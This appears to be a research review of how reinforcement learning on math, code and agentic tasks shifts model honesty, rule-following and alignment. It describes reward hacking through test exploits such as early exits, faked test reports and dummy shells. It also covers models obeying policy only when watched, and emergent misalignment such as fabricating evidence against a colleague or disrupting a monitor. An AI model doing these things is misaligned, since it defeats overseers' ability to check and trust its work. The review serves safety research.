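Math RL has a much clearer effect on whether models admit that they cannot answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They then asked the models unanswerable questions, with instructions to reply "I don't know" when unsure. One set contained math word problems with missing or contradictory information, and another contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admitted ignorance on 30% of the word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. After RL, the other three models did so on at most 1%.

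The reward explains this, and the explanation doesn't depend on the subject being mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. Every training problem had an answer, so guessing could raise the model's score but never lower it.

Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them by, for example, deleting a necessary fact, and a manual check of a sample found that about 87% were valid. At a 10% share, the results on the word problems and the factual questions were as follows:

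| Model | Word problems: ordinary RL | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual: ordinary RL | Factual: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The comparison is well controlled because the two copies of each model differ only in a tenth of their problems. Shi and colleagues do not report repeated seeds, but differences of 70 points or more are far larger than plausible variation between runs. The smallest model needed a 30% share of these problems before it learned to admit ignorance reliably. Accuracy fell moderately, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropping from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

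The factual results are less impressive than they look because the test contained only unanswerable questions. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The accuracy figures rule this out in math, but Shi and colleagues report no test with answerable factual questions.

### Confidence and honesty

A model can also misrepresent what it knows by being too confident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math and on code. They grouped answers by the model's confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In math, with confidence taken from token probabilities, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The average gap fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but a separate measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Averaged over three code tests, the gap fell from 0.339 to 0.287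 and overconfidence rose from 0.314 to 0.339.

The two measures can diverge because the second covers only groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Under the formula Ma and colleagues give, the second measure could never exceed the first, but after RL it does. They therefore probably averaged over only the overconfident answers. If so, RL reduced the total error but made the remaining overconfidence worse.

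The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When the math-trained model stated its confidence in words, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. But the statements became less informative. The chance that a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one dropped from 61% to 53%, barely better than a coin flip. As with admitting ignorance, the outcome also depends heavily on what the grader rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes adding a calibration term to the correctness reward. In Ma and colleagues' math tests, this method cut stated overconfidence to 0.128, with accuracy about a point lower than under ordinary GRPO.

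Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show this most directly for honesty in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained two small models to judge whether a Python function is correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program could check. It could also answer "correct", which was rewarded without checking, so bluffing about a buggy function always earned a reward.

Let *b* be the reward for answering "correct", *r* the reward for a working counterexample, and *p* the rate at which the model's counterexamples work before RL. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that the model stays honest if *pr*/*b* is above 1. For one of their models *p* was 0.735, so the reward for a counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". They tested the rule on code, a logic task and grade-school math. The model ended up honest on more than 20% of the relevant items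 in every run above the threshold, but on 20% or less in most runs well below it. Rewarding counterexamples too much caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

In the math version, the unchecked reply was "I don't know", and the starting model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. The predicted tipping point is therefore where the reward for "I don't know" is 70% of the reward for a correct answer. When the reward for a correct answer was low enough relative to the reward for "I don't know", every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems, even though all the problems had answers. Rewarding admissions of ignorance can therefore easily make a model give them too often. Shi and colleagues avoided this by rewarding them only on unanswerable problems.

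### How far math and code can be compared

Three of these studies allow a comparison of math with code, but none isolates the domain:

| Study | What the two copies shared | What else differed | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Starting model, GRPO | Team, data, training settings | Harmful answers +2.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Latif and colleagues | Base model, team, RL algorithm | Prompt template, data sources, grader | 35.1% unsafe on SORRY-Bench | 25.7% |
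| Ma and colleagues | Starting model, team, GRPO | Batch size, number of updates, test questions | Overconfidence +0.05 | +0.02 |

The best-controlled experiments vary something within a domain. Shi and colleagues vary the share of unanswerable problems, and Bottman and Oblomkov vary the payoffs. The effects are far larger than any difference between math and code in the table. An unsound grader for code could matter more than the choice of code over math, so coding tasks with exploitable tests need separate treatment.

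The dispositions also change by different amounts. Cho and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both ran math RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's harmful answers rose from about 14.5% to 16.9% in Cho and colleagues' study, while its admissions of ignorance on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8% in Shi and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the algorithms and problems differed, but a developer who tested only for harmful compliance would have missed the larger change. None of these studies measured sycophancy or the kind of lying under pressure that MASK tests, so the effect of math or code alone on those remains unknown.

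## Adding or removing agentic environments

In an agentic environment, the model works in steps instead of giving a single answer, as in math, or a single program, as in most coding problems. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. *SENTINEL* (2026) defines agentic RL as training through this kind of interaction, with rewards for finishing the task or for steps along the way. In *Agent World Model* (2026), for example, a completed task receives a reward of 1, a partly completed one receives 0.1 and anything else receives 0, but a badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a negative reward.

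Replacing math problems with agentic tasks therefore changes at least five things:

- The model has tools.
- It takes many steps, so one reward may have to cover a long series of decisions.
- Its actions have side effects, such as edited files or spent money.
- The prompt has a different format, with tool definitions and tool results in it.
- A system prompt often gives the model a role or a goal.

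Comparing a model before and after agentic RL cannot show which feature of the training caused a change. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to use a search tool. Under one test condition, the safety of the models' search queries fell by as much as 68.6% relative to the instruction-tuned starting models. The drop appeared across model families, sizes and RL algorithms, so it is probably not specific to one run. But the search tool, the multi-step format or the additional RL could have caused it.

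Giving a model tools can also change its behaviour without any training. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in a simulated financial system with fixed rules. Some models that followed the rules in text-only settings broke them once they had tools. Chat and agentic tests of the same disposition can therefore give different results, so a study of agentic RL should ideally use both.

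### Tool definitions without agentic work

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) came closest to separating the agentic format from agentic work. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in agentic tests. Nearly all the RL environments used to train those models to be harmless were chats without tools.

The researchers started from a supervised checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4's base model and ran RL on several mixes of harmlessness environments. In the simple environments, a user made a harmful request, and the system prompt was short or absent. For the other mixes, they added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to some of the environments but left the user's messages unchanged. The tools were never useful, and the model was always talking to a person.

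When training included the altered environments, the model improved faster on tests that tempt an agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, but in their results describe a "small but significant" improvement in the rate of progress. The more modest description is safer to rely on.

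This is decent evidence that the format of training affects how well harmlessness carries over to agents, even when the model does no agentic work during training. It doesn't show that the tool definitions were responsible, because the system prompts changed too. Some of the new system prompts described situations where helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, which may have made the training more demanding.

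The experiment also provides little evidence about capability RL, since every environment rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training, rather than side effects of capability training, largely caused Claude 4's blackmail. Part of their evidence is that alignment kept improving during RL. But those RL runs also used only harmlessness environments, so they can't rule out a harmful effect of capability environments. A more direct test would add unused tool definitions to math problems and look for a change in dispositions.

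### Ordinary bug fixing

Khursheed and colleagues tested RL on agentic capability tasks as a control for an experiment on reward hacking. They took two of their character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b and trained each for 50 steps on SWE-smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks. These tasks were not meant to be hackable. The grader restored the original tests before running them, so a model could not pass by editing them.

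One model's constitution simply assigned it a set of rules, while the other's derived the rules from a single value. The table gives the results for both:

| Measure | Assigned rules, before | Assigned rules, after | Value-grounded rules, before | Value-grounded rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on MASK | 18.6% | 25.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Harmful actions in agentic misalignment scenarios | 9.6% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

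Lying rose by 6.6 points in one model and 4.5 in the other, while harmful actions did not rise in either. The rise in lying is quite uncertain because each model was trained only once, and Khursheed and colleagues give no numerical interval for the change. If the spread between runs were 5 points, as Verma found for accuracy, the average rise of about 5.5 points would be 1.6 standard errors from zero, before allowing for the limited number of test questions. That is suggestive but below the usual threshold of about 2.

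The rise in lying could mean that RL was weakening the character training. The models' trained preference for American companies did decline, from choosing them nearly always to choosing them 60% and 77% of the time. But lying had already returned close to the original gpt-oss-20b's rate before the bug-fixing RL began, so a return to the original model's behaviour would not explain a further rise. Alternatively, the models may only have become less evasive, which could raise the measured rate of lying because MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies.

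Khursheed and colleagues did not train the plain gpt-oss-20b on SWE-smith or give the character-trained models an equally long run on math alone, so the result can't show whether the agentic part of the training mattered. It is still useful as a control for RL on deliberately hackable coding tasks. After that training, the lying rates were 29.4% and 20.0%, higher than after ordinary bug fixing for the first model and lower for the second. Without the ordinary tasks, one might have attributed all of the first model's increase to learning to cheat.

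### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Agentic tasks often come with rules about how to do the work, and a grader that checks only the result does not enforce them. Shen built environments to study what RL teaches in this situation. In one, the model has to complete computing jobs before a deadline, either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions cap the total number of requests, but the software records requests above the cap without blocking them. Because the reward measures the work completed, a model that ignores the cap can do more real work and get a higher reward.

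Shen certified that each of these "conflict" tasks met two conditions. Let *C* be the set of ways to carry out the task that obey the rules, and let *V*(τ) be the reward for carrying it out in a particular way τ, measured from a baseline fixed in advance. The first condition is that some τ in *C* achieves the basic goal with *V*(τ) ≥ 0, so the model is never forced to break a rule. The second is that breaking a rule pays:

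$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau)$$

Shen checked the first condition by running an allowed solution through the same tools that the model uses. Shen checked the second by calculating an upper limit on the reward for any allowed solution, then running a violation that earned more. A violation by a trained model counts as profitable only if it also beats that limit. In one reporting task, no allowed solution could earn more than 0.947, but an agent earned the full 1.000 by publishing an out-of-date test report when it had done only 21% of the repairs.

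Each task also has a twin with a higher cap but the same jobs, tools, deadline and scoring, so actions that violate the cap in the original can be acceptable in the twin. This helps distinguish a model that respects the cap from one that has merely become reluctant to use the outside service.

Shen trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO. One copy received only the task reward. Another lost 1 point of reward whenever it broke a rule at any stage of the task. The table shows how they did on 24 pairs of request-cap tasks, with two attempts at each version:

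| Measure | Before RL | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cap: any violation | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Low cap: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Low cap: work completed (maximum 1) | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| High cap: work completed (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

RL on the task reward made the model more capable and more willing to break the cap. The capability gain was real, since the model also completed more work when the higher cap allowed it. A developer who measured only completed work would have missed the increased willingness to break the cap.

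The harm was easier to see in the software-repair environment, where the reward depended on the published test report. Violations rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48. Even with wider permissions, the amount of real repair work fell from 0.93 to 0.21.

### How common the conflicts have to be

Few developers would train only on tasks that reward breaking rules, so Shen also mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones, which had enough authorisation that there was no conflict. Two copies of the model trained on the same 64 underlying cases for the same amount of time, one with a conflict in every task and the other with a conflict in 25% of them.

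On the request-cap tasks, the first copy committed profitable violations in 81.3% of attempts. The second copy, trained on the 25% mix, did so in 18.8%, barely above the original model's 12.5%. But as training on that mix continued, the rate rose to 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts, after 128 updates. Models trained on about 50% and 100% conflict tasks both reached 95.8% by their last checkpoints.

The longer 25% run used 256 different tasks, so only about 64 would have contained a conflict. Making conflicts rarer delayed the learning but did not prevent it. A researcher who stopped at the first comparison would have concluded nearly the opposite, which is a reason to be cautious about short experiments in general.

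Shen does not report an important comparison arm, a model trained only on ordinary tasks. Such a model might learn to make many requests because that is useful under a high cap, then keep making them under a low one. Some of the violations in the mixed runs could come from this habit rather than from the conflict tasks. The missing arm would also show whether agentic RL makes a model more likely to break rules when training has never rewarded it for doing so.

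### What the penalty changed

In theory, a penalty removes the incentive to break a rule if it is larger than the difference between what the best violation and the best allowed solution earn. If these earn 1.00 and 0.95, any penalty above 0.05 is enough. In practice, training also has to find the allowed solutions, and Shen's results suggest that it did. The model trained with the penalty committed no profitable violations under the low cap, but it used the extra requests in 94% of attempts when the cap was higher, so it had not simply learned to avoid extra requests.

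The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the cap. After further training with the penalty, that model still violated the rules in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after further training without it. Penalising violations from the start seems much more effective than trying to remove the behaviour later.

This remedy also depends on a program that can detect every violation. Shen could write one because the environments keep a complete record of the relevant actions. A developer may have no such program for a rule that is vague or that nobody thought to write down.

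Shen then tested whether the models' behaviour carried over to tasks unlike those in training. In these tasks, the model has to publish a piece of work with current test evidence and approval, and the owner changes the requirements partway through. The models had trained only on resource tasks, such as the one with the request cap. The table shows how often they finished the work without breaking a rule, out of 64 attempts on 32 tasks of each kind:

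| New tasks | Before RL | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence requirements | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same, with changing resource permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |

On the first set, the task-only model was about 14 points worse than the original and the model trained with the penalty was about 22 points better, a gap of 36 points. On the second set, task-only training did no harm, and the penalty helped less. All three models fully completed the main task on both sets, so differences in skill at it don't explain the results.

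Shen also rewrote the first kind of task as warehouse, finance, manufacturing and public-service work. Task-only training lowered the rate of safe completion by 23 to 25 points in the first three settings but raised it by 6 points in public services. Training with the penalty raised the rate above the original model's in all four settings.

This is fairly good evidence that RL changed a disposition and not just a habit tied to one task. However, the new tasks were built by the same method, and their instructions state the rules. Each condition has only one trained model, and that model is small. Shen notes that nobody has yet tested whether the effect grows with model size.

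### Obeying a rule only when watched

Shen's tasks reward breaking a rule, but RL can also have odd effects when it rewards following one. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a sales agent a company policy of selling the expensive Pro plan to every customer, although the Free plan was always the right one. The agent received a reward of 1 for a Pro checkout and 0 for any other outcome. A file indicated whether a reviewer was watching, and the policy included a warning that the agent's deployment could be halted if a review found that it had not followed the policy.

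A reviewer watched every training episode, so an agent that always obeyed the policy received the same reward as one that obeyed only when watched. After training, the researchers subtracted the rate of obedience in unwatched episodes from the rate in watched ones. They regard a large gap as a sign of scheming, in which a model complies under oversight but pursues its own goals when unwatched. Here the goal was benign, since disobeying meant recommending the cheaper plan.

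The researchers started with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and first trained it on about 22 million tokens of synthetic documents and 718 examples of agentic work. This training gave it the goal of maximising its total help to people over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the examples showed the model behaving differently when watched. The researchers trained a control copy on only the 100 examples about oversight.

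Both versions then went through the same sales RL with four seeds, for up to 20 steps and without a KL penalty. These are the gaps, in percentage points:

| Starting model | Before RL | After RL, average of four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 35 | 22 |
| With implanted traits | 10 | 95 |

In the control, RL lowered the gap by 13 points. Before RL, the model with the traits had a gap 25 points smaller than the control's. If these two effects simply added, the model with the traits would have a gap of −3 after RL. Its actual gap was 95, so the interaction is about 98 points. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that the implanted traits, not RL alone, are responsible for the scheming. This is right but incomplete, because the traits without RL produced a gap of only 10. The traits seem to have determined which of two equally rewarded policies the model learned during RL.

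After RL, the control's gaps were 39, 31, 12 and 6 points across seeds, partly because some models were still learning to obey everywhere. In the seed with a gap of 31, for example, the gap shrank to 9 points as further training spread obedience to unwatched episodes. By contrast, the model with the traits cited the consequences of oversight as a motive in its reasoning in 11% of watched episodes before RL and in at least 99% afterwards. However, a language model classified this reasoning, and the researchers have not yet checked its labels against human judgments.

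The control is also imperfect because it received far less training before RL, so some of the difference could come from the amount of training rather than the traits it taught. A better control would be trained on an equal volume of neutral documents and examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other policies. One told the agent to skip type checks for customers on the free tier, and the average gap rose from 1 to 61 points. The other told it to send questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model, and the average gap rose from 18 to 43 points. This second gap later shrank in all four seeds and ended at zero in two of them. In the sales task, the gap was still at least 82 points in every seed near the end of the 20 steps. The amount of training therefore matters here too, though more training made the problem smaller on sensitive topics and larger in Shen's mixed runs.

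The effect also depended on the starting model. With Qwen3.8-27B, three of four seeds reached gaps of at least 96 points in the sales task. With the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the gap was 31 points before RL and 25 afterwards.

The learned behaviour carried over between the three tasks in every combination that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried, but not to a less similar test in which the agent summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent. The model with the traits misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of attempts before RL and 5% after sales RL. RL had strengthened a tendency to obey certain policies only when watched, without making the model more deceptive in general.

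The results on MASK are less clear. The model with the traits was less honest than the original Kimi K2.6 by 2.8 standard errors before RL and 3.6 after. The second figure comes from one seed, and the researchers report no direct test of the change from before RL to after. The control went through the same RL, which rewarded it for selling people a plan they didn't need, but its honesty on MASK did not measurably change in the one seed tested.

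## Whether learning to cheat on coding tasks spreads to other behaviour

When a coding task has exploitable tests, RL can teach a model to cheat on them. A more worrying possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Several teams have tested for this by running RL on coding tasks with flawed graders. The tasks and flaws were similar, but some teams found that cheating spread to other behaviour and others found that it did not. The experiments differ in so many other ways that nobody can yet say with much confidence why the results differ.

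Interest in the question grew after Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its production coding environments later misbehaved across its tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious actors. This account of Anthropic's result comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) and *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026).

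### A reproduction with open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to reproduce this with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss. They kept only hard competitive programming problems from the CodeContests collection; Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about 5% of them. They left three exploits open. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

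The arms differed in how the model learned about the exploits. In the hints arm, the system prompt described them in plain English and told the model not to use them. In the documents arm, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, such as fake news articles and blog posts. It then had a short round of instruction tuning, followed by RL with no hints. A third arm unintentionally combined documents and hints. Control copies went through the same RL with the exploits disabled.

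With hints, all four models learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither gpt-oss model did. With both hints and documents, all four models learned to cheat.

To measure misalignment, Golechha and colleagues started from Anthropic's six tests. They dropped two that suited open models poorly and made the grading stricter, because the original judges often mistook confused answers for malicious ones. Two of the remaining tests are sets of questions about the model's views and wishes. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to fabricate the evidence. In Monitor Disruption, it learns that its employer is about to install a system that can detect misaligned thoughts. These are the results for runs that the researchers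 list individually, in percent:

| Source of knowledge | Model | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Olmo 7B | 18 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Hints | Olmo 32B | 27 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Hints | gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 18 | 4.1 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
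| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 44 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 71 | 3 | 14.8 |
| Both | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 16 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Both | gpt-oss-20b, seed 2 | 0 | 14 | 2.3 |

The overall scores look low partly because each is the sum of the four test rates divided by six, as though the two discarded tests had scored zero. Dividing by four would make every score 50% higher.

Most of the misalignment in the Olmo models comes from a single scenario, Frame Colleague. No listed run gave misaligned answers to more than 11.5% of either set of questions. The rates also vary a lot by chance, with gaps of 26 and 27 points on Frame Colleague between 7B runs that differ only in seed.

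In the documents arm, the 32B model's overall score rose significantly compared with the controls. The 7B model scored higher still, but its rise was less clear because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. In the combined arm, scores rose significantly for both Olmo models and gpt-oss-20b but fell significantly for gpt-oss-120b. However, each model had only two seeds, so these tests provide little evidence about variation between training runs.

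The control is probably also weaker than it looks. With the exploits disabled, the problems were so hard that a small model would rarely pass the tests, which left it little to learn from. The control copies therefore probably changed much less during RL than the copies that cheated. Easier problems that the control could learn to solve would have made the comparison fairer.

Two runs of the 7B model raise a further doubt. The researchers confirmed to a reader that the model did not learn to cheat from hints when there was no KL penalty. Yet they list a run with those settings that framed the colleague 18% of the time. The 7B run in the table, which had a penalty and did learn to cheat, framed the colleague equally often. An appendix describes similar rates of cheating with and without the penalty, so the listed run may not be the one that failed to learn to cheat. If it is, learning to cheat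 made no difference to how often the model framed the colleague.

Still, the effects are not small for these models. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B model on insecure code, the standard method for producing emergent misalignment, its overall score rose by only about 4 points.

### Many exploits and no spread

Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a much more varied set of exploitable environments. Some were existing collections of software tasks. Others were new, including a synthetic set whose tasks ran their tests in different ways, which was meant to prevent any single trick from working on all of them. The models received no documents or hints, so they had to find the exploits themselves. Training used no KL penalty.

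Both models found many ways to cheat. For example, a model asked to write a compression algorithm could save the original data in a file, return a short string as the "compressed" version, and read the file back when asked to decompress it. gpt-oss-120b eventually found a way to cheat on nearly all the synthetic tasks as well, by replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success.

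The cheating carried over to held-out coding tasks. Both models attempted exploits much more often than before on ImpossibleBench, School of Reward Hacks and several new environments. In one of these, where the model could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed, cheating rose steadily as the model trained on other tasks. But the transfer was uneven. A model often stopped after trying the first exploit it thought of, even when a little more searching would have revealed one that worked.

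Neither model showed broader misalignment. On Anthropic's six tests, both models had failure rates close to zero before and after RL, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed Monitor Disruption even before training. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment stayed around 1%. For gpt-oss-120b, an automated audit, in which another language model improvises scenarios that invite bad behaviour, also found no significant difference.

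Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make the cheating spread to other behaviour. They continued training with a prompt that called cheating evil and absolutely forbade it, expecting that a model rewarded for disobeying such a prompt might come to see itself as bad. Reward dropped briefly, then recovered as the model went back to cheating. After about 50 updates, scores on the misalignment tests had hardly changed.

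The evidence is fairly convincing for gpt-oss-120b, which cheated often and openly, but less so for Kimi K2.5, because the researchers had trouble finding good training settings for it. They report no repeated seeds, so the result could come from an unusually benign run. Grading differences probably don't explain the contrast with the UK study, because Golechha and colleagues made their judge stricter, which would lower their scores.

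### Where the studies overlap

Jose and Stastny's experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, in which runs with synthetic documents ended up more misaligned than runs without them, belong in the same comparison:

| Study | Starting model | Source of knowledge | Exploits | Spread to other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B | Hints, documents or both | 3 | Yes, mainly on Frame Colleague |
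| Golechha and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Hints, or hints and documents | 3 | Some, on Monitor Disruption |
| Golechha and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Hints, or hints and documents | 3 | Little or none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, with or without documents | 2 | Small without documents, larger with them |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Own exploration | Many | None |

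The model, the source of knowledge and the number of exploits all change together, so almost any of them could account for the last column. But Golechha and colleagues share one model with Yudelson and Ivanov, gpt-oss-120b, and the two papers' results for it agree. Golechha and colleagues saw a minimal increase with hints, and a decrease with hints and documents. The disagreement is about whether results from Olmo and Llama apply to other models.

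### Whether the documents are responsible

Yudelson and Ivanov think it plausible that leaving out synthetic documents affected the result. Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to see it as one trait of a malicious character. Learning to cheat would then bring out that character's other traits. Without the documents, the model might learn cheating merely as a useful skill.

The best evidence that learning to cheat on coding tasks spreads to other behaviour comes from Jose and Stastny. Training on the documents made their model fail Monitor Disruption about 90% of the time before any RL, so the scores here exclude that test. Learning to cheat raised the original model's misalignment score from 0.265 to 0.298, an increase of 0.033. It raised the document-trained model's score from 0.298 to 0.432, an increase about four times as large. RL with the exploits patched raised the document-trained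 model's score only to 0.334, so most of its increase depended on the cheating. Learning to cheat raised the original model's score no more than patched RL raised the document-trained model's.

Jose and Stastny also showed that the documents a model is trained on can determine how learning to cheat changes its other behaviour. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents alone nor RL on exploitable tasks alone substantially changed the model's ethical reasoning, but after both, it gave consequence-based answers much more often. Because the researchers had invented this link, the model must have learned it from the documents.

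However, the documents in the main experiment described cheating as acceptable and were meant to prevent misalignment, but they made it worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an association between cheating and misalignment that the model already had from pretraining. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, did prevent cheating from spreading to other behaviour. In the UK study, by contrast, the 7B model had its highest rates on both agentic tests when given prompts of this kind. Golechha and colleagues ran each version of the prompt only once and caution against reading much into the result.

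Their main arms give only mixed support to the documents explanation. The 7B model's overall score was 10% or more in all four runs with documents, compared with 4.3% with hints alone. For the 32B model, documents made no visible difference. The comparison is also confounded, because the models in the hints arm had already been through Olmo's full supervised stage, while those in the documents arm started from a base model and had only a short round of instruction tuning.

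Training on documents alone can also produce misalignment, and the amount varies considerably between runs. The informal *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B on the UK team's documents. Before any RL, the overall misalignment score rose from 2.3% to 6.2% with one seed and 14.2% with another. When the documents included warnings that their content was false, the scores were 14.7% and 7.3%. The RL runs that followed showed no clear link between cheating and misalignment, although two runs per arm could easily be too few to detect one.

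This variation matters for the larger studies. Golechha and colleagues ran both RL seeds for each model from a single document-trained copy, and Jose and Stastny appear to have done the same with their four runs. Repeating only the RL stage cannot show whether a different round of document training would lead to the same result. Jose and Stastny did train further copies on more diluted mixes of documents and saw similar misalignment before RL, but they did not report running RL on them.

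Some of the UK models became more misaligned with hints alone, so documents cannot be necessary for every kind of spread. Yudelson and Ivanov reply that hints might work similarly, by telling the model that its behaviour counts as reward hacking. However, their own prompt forbidding cheating also named the behaviour, and it had no such effect. They added that prompt after the model had learned to cheat, which may be too late to change what the model associates with cheating.

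### The starting model and its safety training

To test whether gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 are resistant to emergent misalignment, Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned both on examples of insecure code. Both became broadly misaligned. They could still be resistant to misalignment from RL, in which a model learns from its own answers instead of imitating somebody else's.

Yudelson and Ivanov also argue that the UK team did get some misalignment from gpt-oss. But it came mostly from the 20b model. The two teams agree on the 120b model, which is a reason to take the starting model more seriously than Yudelson and Ivanov do.

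Model families differ in how readily cheating itself generalises to new kinds of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes 26 kinds of exploit built into about 750 coding problems. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b were about equally able to cheat, each succeeding about 35% of the time when explicitly asked to look for exploits. But only gpt-oss-20b had become inclined to cheat without being asked, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

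The results of RL on Qwen were similar. EleutherAI tried many variations with the 8B and 14B models, which learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to. Some of the apparent cheating was honest but buggy code that passed inadequate tests.

A model family that generalises cheating easily doesn't necessarily become misaligned easily. gpt-oss readily adopted new exploits in EleutherAI's experiment and in Yudelson and Ivanov's, yet showed less broad misalignment than Olmo. A team that uses cheating on unfamiliar coding tasks as a warning sign of wider misalignment could therefore get false alarms or miss real cases.

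Earlier safety training might explain the difference between Olmo and gpt-oss. The UK team's Olmo models had received at most supervised training, without the later preference tuning and RL. gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5 had completed post-training, and readers of Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that safety training during their original RL may have weakened any link between cheating and malice. But Llama 3.3 70B had also completed post-training, and it still became more misaligned. Another reader proposed that models trained to reason at length are more resistant, which fits Llama and gpt-oss-120b but fits gpt-oss-20b less well. No study has compared copies of one model with and without safety training before teaching them to cheat, so both explanations are guesses based on a handful of models.

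### The variety of exploits and the amount of training

Researchers have made opposite predictions about whether a wider variety of exploits makes cheating more likely to spread. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models could memorise the three exploits available, and that a wider range would force a model to learn a general tendency to seek reward, which might spread further. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range and found no spread. They suggest that repeating a few tricks might instead encourage a model to see itself as a cheater, while learning many different tricks only gives it a set of techniques. They admit that this explanation is somewhat after the fact. No existing experiment varies the number of exploits while keeping the model and the source of knowledge fixed, so neither prediction has been properly tested.

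Too little training seems a less likely explanation, at least for gpt-oss-120b. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 updates of four problems each, and misalignment in their document-trained models stopped rising once the models cheated on nearly every problem. gpt-oss-120b trained on many more kinds of exploit and cheated reliably. Too little training remains a possible explanation for Kimi K2.5.

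The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result either. They used no penalty, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But in a follow-up, UK AISI found about three times as much misalignment in models that reasoned openly about their cheating as in models that did not.

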